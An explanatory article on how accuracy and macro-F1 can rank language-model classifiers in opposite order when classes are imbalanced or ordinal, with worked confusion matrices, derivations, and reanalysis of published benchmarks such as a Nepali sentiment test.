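# Why accuracy and macro-F1 rank language-model classifiers differently when classes are imbalanced or ordered

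## Confusion matrices, accuracy and macro-F1

Accuracy and macro-F1 are two scores for classifiers, programs that give each item one label from a fixed set. Accuracy is the fraction of items that a classifier labels correctly. Macro-F1 averages a score computed for each label, so a rare label counts as much as a common one. The two scores can rank models differently. On a five-point sentiment scale, for example, the model with the highest accuracy may never predict "very negative" or "very positive", and macro-F1 will often rank that model much lower.

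Accuracy and macro-F1 are both computed from the same table of counts. To fill in the table, an evaluator needs a label for every item, and getting those labels from a language model takes some work.

### From a reply to a label

The simplest way to get a label from a language model is to prompt it with the task, the allowed labels and the text, sometimes with a few worked examples. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs Positionally Consistent Ordinal Classifiers?*, asked models to pick from a numbered list from 1 (very negative) to 5 (very positive), and put 25 labelled examples in the prompt.

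Fine-tuning instead trains a model further on labelled examples. Baral, Nepal and Basnet (2026) used both methods in *NEPSEE*, a sentiment benchmark built from Nepali tweets. They fine-tuned encoders, which are models such as BERT that turn a text into a list of numbers rather than generating text. They added a final layer to each encoder with one output per label, and the label with the highest output is the prediction. They also prompted four large language models with the instructions given to their human annotators, and asked for the answer in JSON, a structured text format.

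Scoring on a rubric is similar to prompting with a label list. The prompt describes what earns a 1, a 2 and so on, and the grade serves as the label. If the model returns a finer number, researchers have to divide the scale into classes. *Evaluating LLM Usage for Efficient and Explainable Numerical and Classified Implicit Sentiment* (2026) divides it into five sentiment classes at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, so a score of 0.79 counts as positive and 0.80 as very positive.

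A fine-tuned encoder always returns one of its labels, but a prompted model may wrap the label in a sentence, name two labels or name none, so a small program called a parser has to turn the reply into a label. Parsing errors can go unnoticed. *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) describes a parser for news topics that went through the label list and returned the first label it found anywhere in the reply. It failed on wordy answers, and the researchers replaced it. The same code could do worse on a sentiment scale. If "positive" comes before "very positive" in the list, every reply of "very positive" becomes "positive", and the model seems never to use the top of the scale. Cook and Song (2026), in *LLMs Are Already Confidence-Aware Zero-Shot Classifiers*, avoided this by searching for the longest label first.

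Constrained decoding prevents any replies outside the label set. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the constraint blocks every token that could not continue a valid label. Cook and Song tested nine models on five datasets and found an average accuracy of 0.723 with the constraint and 0.724 without it. Replacing the label words with single letters lowered accuracy to about 0.67. An evaluator with access to the token probabilities can also score each full label by adding the log-probabilities of its tokens. "Very positive" and "very negative" begin with the same token, so the first token separates strong from mild and only the second separates good from bad. *Koa-decision* (2026) gives each class its own token, so a single step determines the label.

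Some replies remain unusable, and evaluators handle them differently. Cook and Song count them as wrong, as do Baral and colleagues, whose language models answered "don't know" or gave no label on 0.6% to 3.3% of test sentences. *TIPS* (2026) also counts them as errors and reports the share of valid replies separately. Herrera-Poyatos, Zuheros and colleagues (2026), in *Small Open-Weight Language Models for Crowd Decision-Making from Textual Opinions*, dropped rejected replies. That is reasonable here because each model read every review ten times and the researchers averaged the remaining replies. Dropping unusable replies when calculating accuracy would inflate the score of any model that produces them mainly on hard items.

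### A three-class example

Suppose a model labels 20 reviews as negative, neutral or positive. A confusion matrix sets the true classes, as rows, against the predicted classes, as columns:

| True class | Predicted negative | Predicted neutral | Predicted positive | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Neutral | 1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| Positive | 0 | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Times predicted | 4 | 4 | 12 | 20 |

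The diagonal holds the 14 correct answers. Every other cell counts one kind of error; for example, the 3 is the number of neutral reviews that the model labeled positive. The Python library scikit-learn, which many researchers use for scoring, lays the matrix out this way. *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* (Opitz, 2024) puts the predictions in the rows, so it is worth checking the axes before reading a matrix.

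A row total is the support of a class, the number of test items that belong to it. A column total is the number of times the model predicted a class. Dividing a column total by the number of items gives the predicted share, which is 0.20 for negative, 0.20 for neutral and 0.60 for positive. Opitz calls the row and column totals "prevalence" and "bias".

Precision is the number of correct predictions of a class divided by all the model's predictions of that class, while recall divides the same number by all the examples that belong to the class. The model labeled 12 reviews positive and was right about 9, so its precision on that class is 9/12, or 0.75. There were 10 positive reviews in total, so its recall is 9/10, or 0.90.

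F1 combines the two as their harmonic mean, a kind of average that stays close to the lower value. For a class $k$ with $c_k$ correct answers, $p_k$ predictions and support $s_k$, precision is $P_k = c_k/p_k$ and recall is $R_k = c_k/s_k$. Substituting these into the harmonic mean simplifies it:

$$F1_k = \frac{2P_kR_k}{P_k+R_k} = \frac{2c_k}{p_k+s_k}$$

In words, F1 is twice the correct answers divided by the sum of predictions and support. For the example:

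| Class | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 3/4 = 0.75 | 3/4 = 0.75 | 6/8 = 0.75 |
| Neutral | 2/4 = 0.50 | 2/6 = 0.33 | 4/10 = 0.40 |
| Positive | 9/12 = 0.75 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 18/22 = 0.82 |

The count form shows that F1 depends on predictions and support only through their sum. The neutral class would still score 0.40 if the model had made 6 neutral predictions on 4 neutral reviews and got 2 right, but its precision and recall would be swapped. Opitz makes the general point that F1 does not reflect how a class's errors divide between false alarms and misses.

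If a model never predicts a label, that label's precision is 0/0, which is undefined. Raschka warns in *How can the F1-score help with dealing with class imbalance?* that some software packages then stop with an error, while others silently substitute zero. The count form of F1 avoids this problem because it gives 0 when a label has no correct answers and a support above zero. scikit-learn's *f1_score* uses an equivalent formula, written with true positives, false positives and false negatives, which is undefined only for a class missing from both the true labels and the predictions.

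### Four ways to sum up the table

Let $N$ be the number of items and $K$ the number of classes. Accuracy adds up the diagonal:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_k c_k$$

Here it is 14/20, or 0.70. Macro-F1 takes the F1 of each class and averages them without weights:

$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k F1_k = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{2c_k}{p_k+s_k}$$

The example gives (0.75 + 0.40 + 0.82)/3, or 0.66. (Some papers give the name macro-F1 to a different formula, the harmonic mean of average precision and average recall.) Macro recall, also called balanced accuracy, leaves precision out:

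$$\text{macro recall} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_k \frac{c_k}{s_k}$$

This also rounds to 0.66, by coincidence. Opitz interprets macro recall as the chance that the model classifies an item correctly when we pick a class at random and then an item from that class. Accuracy is the same chance for an item picked at random from the whole test set. When all classes have equal support, the two draws are equivalent, so macro recall equals accuracy.

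Weighted F1 averages the same class scores as macro-F1, but in proportion to support:

$$\text{weighted F1} = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{N}\,F1_k$$

Half of all items are in the positive class, so that class supplies half the weight, and the result is 0.68. Printed score reports often include weighted recall, which equals accuracy because weighting $c_k/s_k$ by $s_k/N$ cancels the support $s_k$.

Papers also report a micro-F1, which pools the counts of all classes before dividing. When each item has exactly one true label and one predicted label, micro-F1 is accuracy under another name. The predictions then add up to $N$, and so do the supports:

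$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2\sum_k c_k}{\sum_k p_k+\sum_k s_k} = \frac{2\sum_k c_k}{2N} = \text{accuracy}$$

*Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) proves the same result by tracking individual errors. Each wrong answer is a false positive for the predicted class and a false negative for the true class. The whole table therefore contains as many false positives as false negatives (six of each in the example), so pooled precision, pooled recall and their harmonic mean are equal.

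The proof requires a predicted label for every item, which unusable replies don't provide. Suppose two of the six wrong answers in the example had been unreadable, and the evaluator left them out of every column. Accuracy over all 20 reviews would still be 0.70, but the columns would add up to 18, and micro-F1 would rise to 28/38, or 0.74, with no more correct answers than before. Macro-F1 can rise in the same way, since a smaller $p_k$ raises the F1 of any class with correct answers. Cook and Song avoided this in their macro-F1 by assigning each invalid reply to one of the incorrect classes for that item, spreading these replies as evenly as they could. Few replies were invalid in their case, and the error rate ranged from 0.22% for the smallest Gemma 4 model they tested to 0.01% for the largest.

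### Ordered labels, imbalance and collapse

None of the formulas uses the order of the labels in the example, so rearranging the three classes in both the rows and the columns leaves every score unchanged. This suits nominal labels, such as the news topics "sports" and "business", because no topic lies between two others. Ordinal labels have a natural order but no fixed distances. "Very positive" lies beyond "positive", but we can't assume that the step between them is as large as the one from "neutral" to "positive". Some neighbouring labels differ in strength but not in direction. "Very positive" is an intensity class in this sense when compared with "positive", but "neutral" is not.

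When classes are ordered, people who disagree often choose adjacent labels. Baral and colleagues had two annotators label sentences on a five-point scale. Among the sentences that both placed on the scale, the annotators chose the same label for only 49.5%, but their labels were at most one step apart for 95.6%. Accuracy treats one-step and four-step errors the same, while ordinal measures distinguish between them.

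Raschka defines an imbalanced dataset as one with a non-uniform distribution of class labels, which in a confusion matrix means unequal row totals. These totals depend only on the labeled data, so they are the same for every model in a comparison. The two Nepali annotators, for example, agreed on the neutral label for 1,038 sentences and on the strongly negative label for only 22, a ratio of 47 to 1.

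Class collapse means that a model never or almost never predicts a class that appears in the test data. The column for that class in the confusion matrix is then empty or nearly empty, while its row is not. The classes in the example are imbalanced, with supports of 4, 6 and 10, but there is no collapse because the model predicts all three labels.

Class collapse can also occur when the test classes are equal in size. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, tested five models on two-label tasks, with equal numbers of test items in each class and, in most conditions, equal numbers of examples in the prompt. When the labels were "circle" and "square", all five models answered "circle" to practically every query. With the ordinary words "positive" and "negative" and eight examples in the prompt, four of the five answered "positive" between 88%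 and 91% of the time. Guo and Yuan's term "label collapse" is stricter than class collapse because it means giving the same answer to every input, but the two are equivalent when there are only two labels.

A class F1 of zero is weaker evidence of collapse than it looks, because a model also scores zero if it uses the label but is wrong every time. In a five-item example in scikit-learn's user guide, one class has an F1 of 0.00 even though the model predicted it once, on the wrong item. Baral and colleagues report that MuRIL, an encoder pretrained on Indian languages, got an F1 of 0 on "strongly positive". The model may never have predicted that label, or it may have predicted it several times and been wrong each time. The predicted share separates these cases because it is zero only if the model never used the label.

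## How the two scores come to rank models in opposite order

Accuracy and macro-F1 both average over the classes but weight them differently. A model that never predicts two rare labels loses little accuracy but much of its macro-F1.

In a comparison of models, the order matters more than the values. Labatut and Cherifi (2011), in *Evaluation of Performance Measures for Classifiers Comparison*, treat two scores as equivalent if they rank classifiers in the same order on the same dataset, even when the numbers differ. Accuracy and macro-F1 are not equivalent in this sense, because they can rank the same classifiers differently on the same dataset.

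### Two sets of weights

Multiplying and dividing each class's correct answers by its support turns accuracy into an average of recalls:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k \frac{s_k}{N}\cdot\frac{c_k}{s_k} = \sum_k \pi_k R_k$$

Here $\pi_k = s_k/N$ is the share of the test set that belongs to class $k$. *The Optimal Ranking Tradeoffs Between Two Ranking Scores in Two-Class Classification* (Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck, 2026) gives the two-class version, in which the weighted mean of the two recalls is accuracy if the weights are the class shares and balanced accuracy if the weights are equal. A class with 3% of the items can thus add at most 0.03 to accuracy, but it can add up to 0.20 to macro-F1 when there are five classes.

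Macro-F1 also averages F1 scores where this formula averages recalls, but a little algebra removes that difference. Since $F1_k = 2c_k/(p_k+s_k)$, the correct answers in a class are $c_k = \tfrac{1}{2}(p_k+s_k)\,F1_k$. Adding them up over the classes and dividing by $N$ gives

$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_k \frac{s_k+p_k}{2N}\,F1_k \qquad\qquad \text{macro-F1} = \sum_k \frac{1}{K}\,F1_k$$

Both scores are weighted means of the same class F1 scores. In accuracy, a class's weight is the average of its share of the true labels and its share of the predicted labels. If a class is rare and the model never predicts it, its weight is only half its true share, so its F1 of zero has little effect on accuracy.

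### Two models on a five-point scale

Suppose two models label 1,000 reviews on a scale from very negative to very positive. The true counts are 30, 200, 400, 330 and 40, so the two ends together hold 7% of the reviews. Model A never uses the ends:

| True class | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
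| Negative | 0 | 170 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Neutral | 0 | 25 | 350 | 25 | 0 | 400 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 40 | 290 | 0 | 330 |
| Very positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 | 40 |
| Times predicted | 0 | 225 | 420 | 355 | 0 | 1,000 |

Model B differs only in using the ends. It finds most of the extreme reviews, but it also labels some mild reviews as extreme:

| True class | Very negative | Negative | Neutral | Positive | Very positive | Support |
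|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 20 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| Negative | 25 | 145 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Neutral | 0 | 25 | 350 | 25 | 0 | 400 |
| Positive | 0 | 0 | 40 | 255 | 35 | 330 |
| Very positive | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | 28 | 40 |
| Times predicted | 45 | 180 | 420 | 292 | 63 | 1,000 |

The F1 of each class is twice the correct answers divided by predictions plus support:

| | Model A | Model B |
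|---|---|---|
| Very negative | 0/30 = 0.000 | 40/75 = 0.533 |
| Negative | 340/425 = 0.800 | 290/380 = 0.763 |
| Neutral | 700/820 = 0.854 | 700/820 = 0.854 |
| Positive | 580/685 = 0.847 | 510/622 = 0.820 |
| Very positive | 0/40 = 0.000 | 56/103 = 0.544 |
| **Macro-F1** | **0.500** | **0.703** |
| **Accuracy** | **0.810** | **0.798** |

B gets 48 extreme reviews right that A gets wrong (20 very negative and 28 very positive). It also gets 60 mild reviews wrong that A gets right (25 negative and 35 positive). Accuracy counts every review equally, so B ends up 12 reviews behind, and its accuracy is 0.012 lower.

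The F1 scores of the two end classes rise from zero with A to just over one half with B, which adds 0.215 to B's macro-F1. The scores of the two classes beside them fall slightly, which subtracts only 0.013. This loss is small partly because these classes are large and partly because B's precision on them is higher. For "negative", recall falls from 0.85 with A to 0.725 with B, but B mislabels fewer very negative reviews as "negative", so precision rises from 0.76 to 0.81.

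A's lead in accuracy depends on how rare extreme reviews are in this test set. B correctly classifies 48 more of the 70 extreme reviews than A does, but 60 fewer of the other 930. If each class's recall stayed the same and the extreme classes grew in proportion from 7% of the reviews to about 8.6%, the two models would tie on accuracy. Beyond that, B would lead on both accuracy and macro-F1. B already leads on macro recall, which weights every class equally, by 0.748 to 0.521.

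Labatut and Cherifi still recommend plain accuracy for comparing classifiers, along with the rates for individual classes, because both are easy to interpret. Following that advice would reveal A's two recalls of zero beside its accuracy of 0.810, whereas a leaderboard that lists only accuracy would hide them.

### What one more correct answer is worth

The same reversal appears with single corrections. Correcting one item of class $k$ that a model has labelled as class $j$ raises accuracy by $1/N$, whatever the class.

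For macro-F1, write $Z_k = p_k + s_k$ for the predictions and support of a class added together. The correction raises $c_k$ and $p_k$ by one and lowers $p_j$ by one, while the supports stay as they were. Class $k$ goes from $2c_k/Z_k$ to $2(c_k+1)/(Z_k+1)$, and class $j$ goes from $2c_j/Z_j$ to $2c_j/(Z_j-1)$. Subtracting the old values from the new ones and dividing by $K$ gives

$$\Delta\,\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\left[\frac{2-F1_k}{Z_k+1} + \frac{F1_j}{Z_j-1}\right]$$

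The first term is the gain from the new correct answer, and the second is the gain from removing a false alarm in class $j$. F1 lies between 0 and 1, so the numerator of the first term lies between 1 and 2. Its denominator varies much more and is small when the class has few items and few predictions.

Here are three possible corrections to Model A:

| Correction | Added to accuracy | Added to macro-F1 |
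|---|---|---|
| First correct "very negative", previously "negative" | 0.001 | 0.0133 |
| First correct "very positive", previously "positive" | 0.001 | 0.0100 |
| One more correct "neutral", previously "positive" | 0.001 | 0.0005 |

For the second row, $Z_k$ is 40 and the first term is 2/41, or 0.049. The second term adds 0.001, and dividing by five gives 0.010. That one review raises macro-F1 about 19 times as much as the neutral one. The gain shrinks as a model uses the label more, so the next correct "very positive" prediction would add only 0.003 for B.

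In *Rare Disease Classification in Video Capsule Endoscopy*, Patel and Jha (2026) derive a first-order version of this formula and build a decision rule on it. Their models classify images from a swallowed camera, and the rare findings that matter to a doctor make up less than 1% of the labelled frames. The rule does not change the trained model, and it moves a frame to another class only if the expected change in macro-F1 is positive.

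We can do the same calculation for A. Take a review that A would label "positive", and suppose it is "very positive" with probability $q$ and otherwise "positive". Switching the label to "very positive" raises macro-F1 by 0.0100 if the switch is right and lowers it by only 0.0003 if it is wrong, because A never uses that label and its F1 is already zero. The switch therefore raises expected macro-F1 whenever $q$ is above about 3%, but it raises expected accuracy only when $q$ is above 50%. For B, whose F1 on that label is already above zero, the macro-F1 threshold is about 32%.

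A and B could therefore be the same model with two decision rules. They could use the same probabilities and tell the classes apart equally well, and the two scores would still rank them in opposite order. Patel and Jha's results weakly support this. On one dataset, their decision rule raised the macro-F1 of an ensemble of three models from 0.236 to 0.278 without retraining. But the test set had few videos, and the uncertainty interval for the gain includes zero. The rule also put extra weight on recall for the rarest third of the classes, so it did not target macro-F1 exactly.

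### Ceilings for a model that omits labels

If a model never predicts $m$ of the $K$ classes, and all of them occur in the test data, those classes have an F1 of zero. The others can reach 1 at most, so

$$\text{macro-F1} \le \frac{K-m}{K} = 1-\frac{m}{K}$$

The model also gets every item in the omitted classes wrong. It can get all the others right, so

$$\text{accuracy} \le 1-\sum_{k\ \text{omitted}}\pi_k$$

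A model that never predicts either end of our scale can score at most 0.60 on macro-F1 and 0.93 on accuracy. The macro-F1 ceiling depends on how many classes the model omits, while the accuracy ceiling depends on how many items belong to those classes, so omitting rare classes lowers the macro-F1 ceiling much more.

A model can reach the accuracy ceiling but not quite the one for macro-F1. The 70 extreme reviews have to get some label, and wherever they go they lower the precision of another class. Suppose A made no mistakes at all on the three middle classes and still labelled the extremes as their milder neighbours. Its accuracy would be 0.93 and its macro-F1 0.575. It would then be 13 points ahead of B on accuracy and still 13 points behind on macro-F1, so no improvement in the middle of the scale could undo the reversal. (The highest macro-F1 possible without the ends is 0.584. Oddly,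 it requires labelling every extreme review "neutral", because the largest class suffers least from false alarms and macro-F1 takes no account of the order of the labels.)

A less strict limit applies when a model uses a label only occasionally. If its recall on a class is $R$, its F1 on that class is at most $2R/(1+R)$, which it reaches when every prediction of the class is right. A model that finds a tenth of the very positive reviews therefore can't have an F1 above about 0.18 on that class. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* (2026) proves a bound of the same form for tasks where an item can have several labels and the model chooses from a shortlist. In that bound, $R$ is the fraction of items with a given label whose shortlists include that label.

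We can also use the ceiling to rule out omissions without seeing a model's confusion matrix. B's macro-F1 of 0.703 is above 0.60, so B can't have omitted two classes. On a five-point scale, only a macro-F1 above 0.80 shows that a model used every label.

A low macro-F1 doesn't prove that a model has collapsed. A hypothetical Model C might get half of every class right and use each label exactly as often as it occurs. Its precision, recall and F1 would then be 0.50 in all five classes, so its macro-F1 would be 0.50, the same as A's. But C is mediocre on every class, while A does well on the middle classes and never predicts the two at the ends.

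Accuracy distinguishes C, which scores 0.50, from A, which scores 0.81. But high accuracy with low macro-F1 shows only that a model did poorly on some small classes, not that it never predicted them.

The test set alone can also lower macro-F1. *Retrieval-Augmented Classification of Environmental Mitigations in Hydropower Licensing Documents* (2026) averages F1 over 135 categories, of which 53 occur in the test set. Its scoring rule counts the other 82 as zero, so even a perfect system would score only 53/135, or 0.393.

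### When the rankings must agree

A model that makes the same predictions as another but corrects some of its mistakes scores higher on both accuracy and macro-F1. Each correction adds $1/N$ to accuracy and, by the formula above, always raises macro-F1. In *Good Classification Measures and How to Find Them*, Gösgens, Zhiyanov and colleagues (2021) call this property monotonicity and prove that accuracy has it and that macro-averaging preserves it.

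If one model has higher recall and higher F1 than another on every class, it must also rank higher on both accuracy and macro-F1. Higher recall on every class guarantees higher accuracy, and higher F1 on every class guarantees higher macro-F1.

With only two classes, the recalls are enough to compare models, because every miss in one class is a false alarm in the other. Piérard, Halin and colleagues (2024) observe in *Foundations of the Theory of Performance-Based Ranking* that people who compare two models by their recalls will all prefer the one that is higher on both classes. When each model is higher on one class, few people would name a winner without knowing what the application needs.

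With three or more classes, higher recall on every class does not guarantee higher macro-F1. Suppose we change B so that it gets one more neutral review right and labels the other 49 neutral reviews it misclassifies "very positive". No recall falls, and accuracy rises from 0.798 to 0.799. But "very positive" now has 49 more false positives, so its F1 drops from 0.544 to 0.368 and macro-F1 falls from 0.703 to 0.686. The two scores rank the original and changed versions of B in opposite order, even though neither version omits a label.

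Reversals are less likely when classes are the same size, but they can still happen. Gösgens and colleagues compared the ten leading models on ImageNet, an image dataset with equal classes, and found that the scores they tested mostly agreed, with some disagreement from fifth place down. Accuracy and macro-F1 can disagree on balanced data when a model collapses onto one class. On a test set of 100 positive and 100 negative reviews, a model that always answers "positive" has an accuracy of 0.50 and a macro-F1 of 0.33. A model that gets 49 of each class right scores 0.49 on both, so it ranks lower on accuracy but higher on macro-F1.

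Piérard, Halin and colleagues also object to ranking models by macro-averaged scores. Part of their set of axioms for a sound ranking covers hybrids that choose at random between existing models, and accuracy satisfies that part while macro-averaged scores violate it. In our example, suppose one model behaves like A on the two negative classes and like B on the two positive ones, and a second model does the reverse. Their macro-F1 scores are 0.603 and 0.599. If we toss a coin for each review to decide which model labels it, the expected counts give a macro-F1 of 0.649, higher than either model's. The hybrid's accuracy is 0.804, between the two models' 0.803 and 0.805. The coin toss adds no information about any review, but it gives the hybrid some correct answers at both ends of the scale, and the first few correct answers in a class raise macro-F1 most.

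Averaging accuracy and macro-F1 is not a neutral way to rank the models either. B's average is 0.750 and A's is 0.655, but only because B leads by 0.203 on macro-F1 while A leads by 0.012 on accuracy. Piérard, Deliège and Van Droogenbroeck warn that, with two classes, the ranking given by the mean of two scores need not lie between the two original rankings and can reproduce one of them.

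## Reversals measured in published comparisons

Reversals like the one between models A and B occur in published comparisons of language models, although in some of them the order depends on only a few test items. The most detailed case is NEPSEE, the Nepali sentiment benchmark. Baral and colleagues reported accuracy and macro-F1 for 12 fine-tuned encoder set-ups and five prompted language models on the same test sentences.

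### Nepali sentiment on five points

The test set has 479 sentences from tweets by Nepali politicians and journalists, labelled on a scale from strongly negative to strongly positive. The two annotators agreed on the direction of the sentiment but not its strength in 104 sentences, so these carry two neighbouring labels. Lenient scoring accepts either label, while strict scoring uses only the other 375 sentences. A separate three-class task merges each strong label with its milder neighbour.

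Each cell below gives accuracy, then macro-F1. The first three models are encoders, with scores averaged over three training runs. The other three are large language models prompted without labelled examples.

| Model | Five points, lenient | Five points, strict | Three classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| NepBERTa | 0.863 / 0.721 | 0.830 / 0.638 | 0.891 / 0.877 |
| IndicBERTv2 | 0.859 / 0.734 | 0.826 / 0.640 | 0.881 / 0.867 |
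| MuRIL | 0.821 / 0.487 | 0.781 / 0.470 | 0.850 / 0.831 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.862 / 0.838 | 0.824 / 0.750 | 0.891 / 0.896 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.795 / 0.786 | 0.744 / 0.658 | 0.887 / 0.891 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.770 / 0.705 | 0.707 / 0.563 | 0.887 / 0.882 |

The gap in lenient accuracy between NepBERTa, an encoder pretrained on Nepali news, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 is equivalent to less than one sentence. On macro-F1, Claude leads NepBERTa by about 0.12 (95% confidence interval 0.036 to 0.187). It leads IndicBERTv2, the best encoder on macro-F1, by about 0.10, with an interval that barely excludes zero (0.002 to 0.186). Under strict scoring, NepBERTa moves ahead of Claude on accuracy, but only by about two sentences, which is closer to a tie than a reversal.

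MuRIL shows a clearer reversal, ranking seventh of the 17 on lenient accuracy and last on macro-F1, below even a simple baseline built on word and character frequencies. It beats Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash by 0.026 on accuracy, or about 12 sentences, but trails it by 0.30 on macro-F1. Baral and colleagues give no confidence interval for this pair. A rough calculation that treats the two accuracies as independent gives a margin of about 0.05 either way, so the accuracy lead could be chance. The macro-F1 gap is much less likely to be chance, because the intervals they do give for five-point comparisons extend at most about 0.10 from the estimate. MuRIL's accuracy lead over Gemini 3.1 Pro is twice as large, about 24 sentences, but it still trails that model by 0.22 on macro-F1.

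NepBERTa classifies 33 more sentences correctly than Gemini 3.8 Flash, an accuracy lead that is unlikely to be chance. Gemini's lead on macro-F1 is less certain, because its interval runs from −0.011 to 0.131 and so includes zero.

MuRIL has an F1 of zero on "strongly positive", and no encoder averages above 0.22 on "strongly negative". Since MuRIL's macro-F1 is still 0.487, its F1 on the three middle classes must average roughly 0.7 to 0.8. Much like Model A, it does well on the middle classes but poorly on the extremes.

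Lenient scoring makes this weakness cheap in accuracy. Only 11 test sentences accept "strongly positive" and nothing else, and only 7 accept "strongly negative" alone. A model that never used either label could still reach an accuracy of 0.962, while its macro-F1 could not exceed 0.60. A model that does use the strong labels also gets credit for them on the mixed sentences. The support of "strongly positive" then depends partly on the model's own answers, which can't happen when each item has one true label. (The published scores for always answering "positive" fit this way of counting.)

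Of the 2,235 training sentences, only 14 are labeled strongly negative alone and 43 strongly positive alone. Another 106 combine strongly negative with a second label, and 437 do the same with strongly positive. In training, each of the two labels got half the weight. Baral and colleagues attribute the encoders' trouble with these two classes to the shortage of examples. The prompted models did not learn from the training set, so its label counts could not affect them.

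Merging the intensity classes removes most of the disagreement between the two scores. On three classes, MuRIL is behind Gemini 3.8 Flash on both, and Claude's macro-F1 lead over NepBERTa shrinks to 0.019, with an interval from −0.015 to 0.051. The researchers trained separate encoders for the three-class task, so the three-class results are not just the five-point predictions with labels merged. Still, models that differ in macro-F1 by 0.30 on five points and by 0.06 on three probably differ mainly in how they handle intensity.

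The comparison has other limits. Each language model was given only one prompt, and Claude was given sentences in batches of 40 to 60 while the others were given one at a time. The benchmark also excludes 1,704 sentences on which the annotators disagreed about polarity, so all the scores are higher than they would be on ordinary tweets. Above all, with 7 and 11 purely extreme sentences in the test set, a few different answers could change a class's F1 substantially.

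### Historical newspapers and a lead of six mentions

*Approaches to Analysing Historical Newspapers Using LLMs* (Dobranić, Munda and colleagues, 2026) tests four models for judging how Slovene newspapers before the First World War wrote about groups such as Germans or Istrians. The test used 371 hand-labelled mentions, of which 44 were negative, 287 neutral and 40 positive. The scanned text contained recognition errors. GaMS3, a model adapted to Slovene, had the highest accuracy, while Google's general-purpose Gemma 3 had the highest macro-F1. The last row of the table gives scores, calculated from the class counts, for a baseline that always answers "neutral".

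| Model | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | F1 negative | F1 neutral | F1 positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaMS3 12B | 0.695 | 0.538 | 0.478 | 0.794 | 0.343 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.679 | 0.555 | 0.477 | 0.776 | 0.411 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.485 | 0.459 | 0.406 | 0.545 | 0.427 |
| DeepSeek-R1 distilled 7B | 0.253 | 0.244 | 0.269 | 0.267 | 0.197 |
| Always "neutral" | 0.774 | 0.291 | 0 | 0.872 | 0 |

(The paper also prints GaMS's negative F1 as 0.488, but its precision and recall on that class give 0.478.)

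Gemma's lead on macro-F1 comes entirely from the positive class. The two models are level on negative mentions, and GaMS is slightly better on neutral ones. This pattern is expected because neutral mentions make up 77% of the test set but count for only a third of macro-F1.

A sample of 371 mentions is too small to rank GaMS and Gemma on either accuracy or macro-F1. GaMS's lead on accuracy is about six mentions. A standard paired test would find that lead significant only if GaMS was right on six mentions that Gemma got wrong, and Gemma was never right where GaMS was wrong. Gemma's lead on macro-F1 is also small. GaMS found 12 of the 40 positive mentions, a recall of 0.30 with a 95% interval of about 0.18 to 0.45. If it had labelled two more of them "positive" instead of "neutral", it would have matched Gemma's macro-F1. Dobranić and colleagues describe Gemma's macro-F1 as only slightly higher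 and give no confidence intervals.

The researchers chose GaMS for the full newspaper collection because it had the best accuracy, the best weighted F1 and the best results on neutral mentions, which dominate the collection. They wanted to measure how often each group appears in a good or bad light. GaMS's precision and recall imply that it labelled 94 mentions "negative" and 30 "positive", while the true counts were 44 and 40. A count based on its labels would therefore more than double the share of negative mentions. This skew is visible in the predicted shares but not in accuracy or macro-F1. The researchers warn that their summaries may under-represent positive evaluations.

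### Always giving the commonest answer

Adding the "neutral" baseline to the newspaper study's comparison produces a larger reversal than any between two of its models. The baseline would rank first on accuracy, eight points ahead of GaMS, but fourth of five on macro-F1. It would still beat DeepSeek-R1 on both scores. This is possible on macro-F1 because a high F1 on one class can give a higher average than poor F1 scores on all three classes.

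In *Female YouTube Content Creators in Bangladesh* (2026), a general sentiment model labelled 54.3% of comments on health and fitness videos correctly, with a macro-F1 of 0.439. Always answering "positive" would have been right on 71% of the comments but would have had a macro-F1 of about 0.28. The constant answer therefore ranks above the model on accuracy and below it on macro-F1.

Some trained models give all or nearly all inputs the same label. *Assessing Suicide Risk in Arabic Crisis Helpline Calls* (2026) reports a small generative model that never marked a call as high risk and had a macro-F1 of 41.18 out of 100. For a two-class task in which the model always gives the same answer, that score implies that about 70% of the calls were not high risk, so the model's accuracy was also about 70%. On a different label, "at risk", three Arabic encoders flagged almost every caller, and their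 macro-F1 was between 33.63 and 37.22. Macro-F1 was low for all four models, so recall on the risk class is needed to distinguish the three that flagged almost everyone from the one that missed every high-risk call.

### Texts with several topics

Micro-F1 often appears beside macro-F1 in studies where a text can have several labels. There it is no longer accuracy under another name. A model answers yes or no for every label, and micro-F1 pools those decisions:

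$$\text{micro-F1} = \frac{2 \times \text{correctly assigned labels}}{\text{assigned labels} + \text{true labels}}$$

When a text can have several labels, micro-F1 need not equal accuracy, because the number of assigned labels can differ from the number of true ones and micro-F1 doesn't count correct "no" answers. *Discrete Diffusion Language Models Are Training-Free Multi-Label Classifiers* uses a Reuters news test in which articles have on average 1.2 of 20 possible topics. Answering "no" for every topic would get 94% of the individual decisions right but score zero on micro-F1.

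The model in that test was LLaDA, a diffusion language model, which fills in blanked-out tokens anywhere in a text instead of writing from left to right. In the first procedure, one prompt listed all 20 topics and left a blank for each yes-or-no answer. LLaDA answered yes to "earn" (company earnings) for all 1,000 articles. This topic applies to about 40% of them, which helped keep micro-F1 at 41.6, but macro-F1 was only 10.9. In the second procedure, each topic had its own prompt. Macro-F1 rose to 38.2 and micro-F1 fell slightly, to 40.6.

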